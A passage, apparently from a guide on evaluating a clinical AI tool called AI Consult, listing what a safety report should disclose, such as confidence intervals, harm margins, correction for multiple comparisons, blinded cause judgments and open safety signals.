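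- Absolute and relative differences, each with a confidence interval. Where the evaluator adjusted a result, the raw figures should appear beside it, with an explanation if the two point in different directions.
- The margin for each important harm and the date when the evaluator fixed it. If there was no margin, the report should say so and should not claim that the systems are equally safe.
- The number of comparisons, which of them the evaluator planned, and the results with and without correction.
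- Who judged the cause of each event, and whether they knew which system was involved.
- Any explanation that somebody thought of after seeing the results, marked as such, with the test that could prove it wrong.
- Every signal that is still open, what result would close it, who will pursue it and by when. For AI Consult, the list would include the diabetes difference, the unequal loss of patients, and the possible increase in deaths and admissions.
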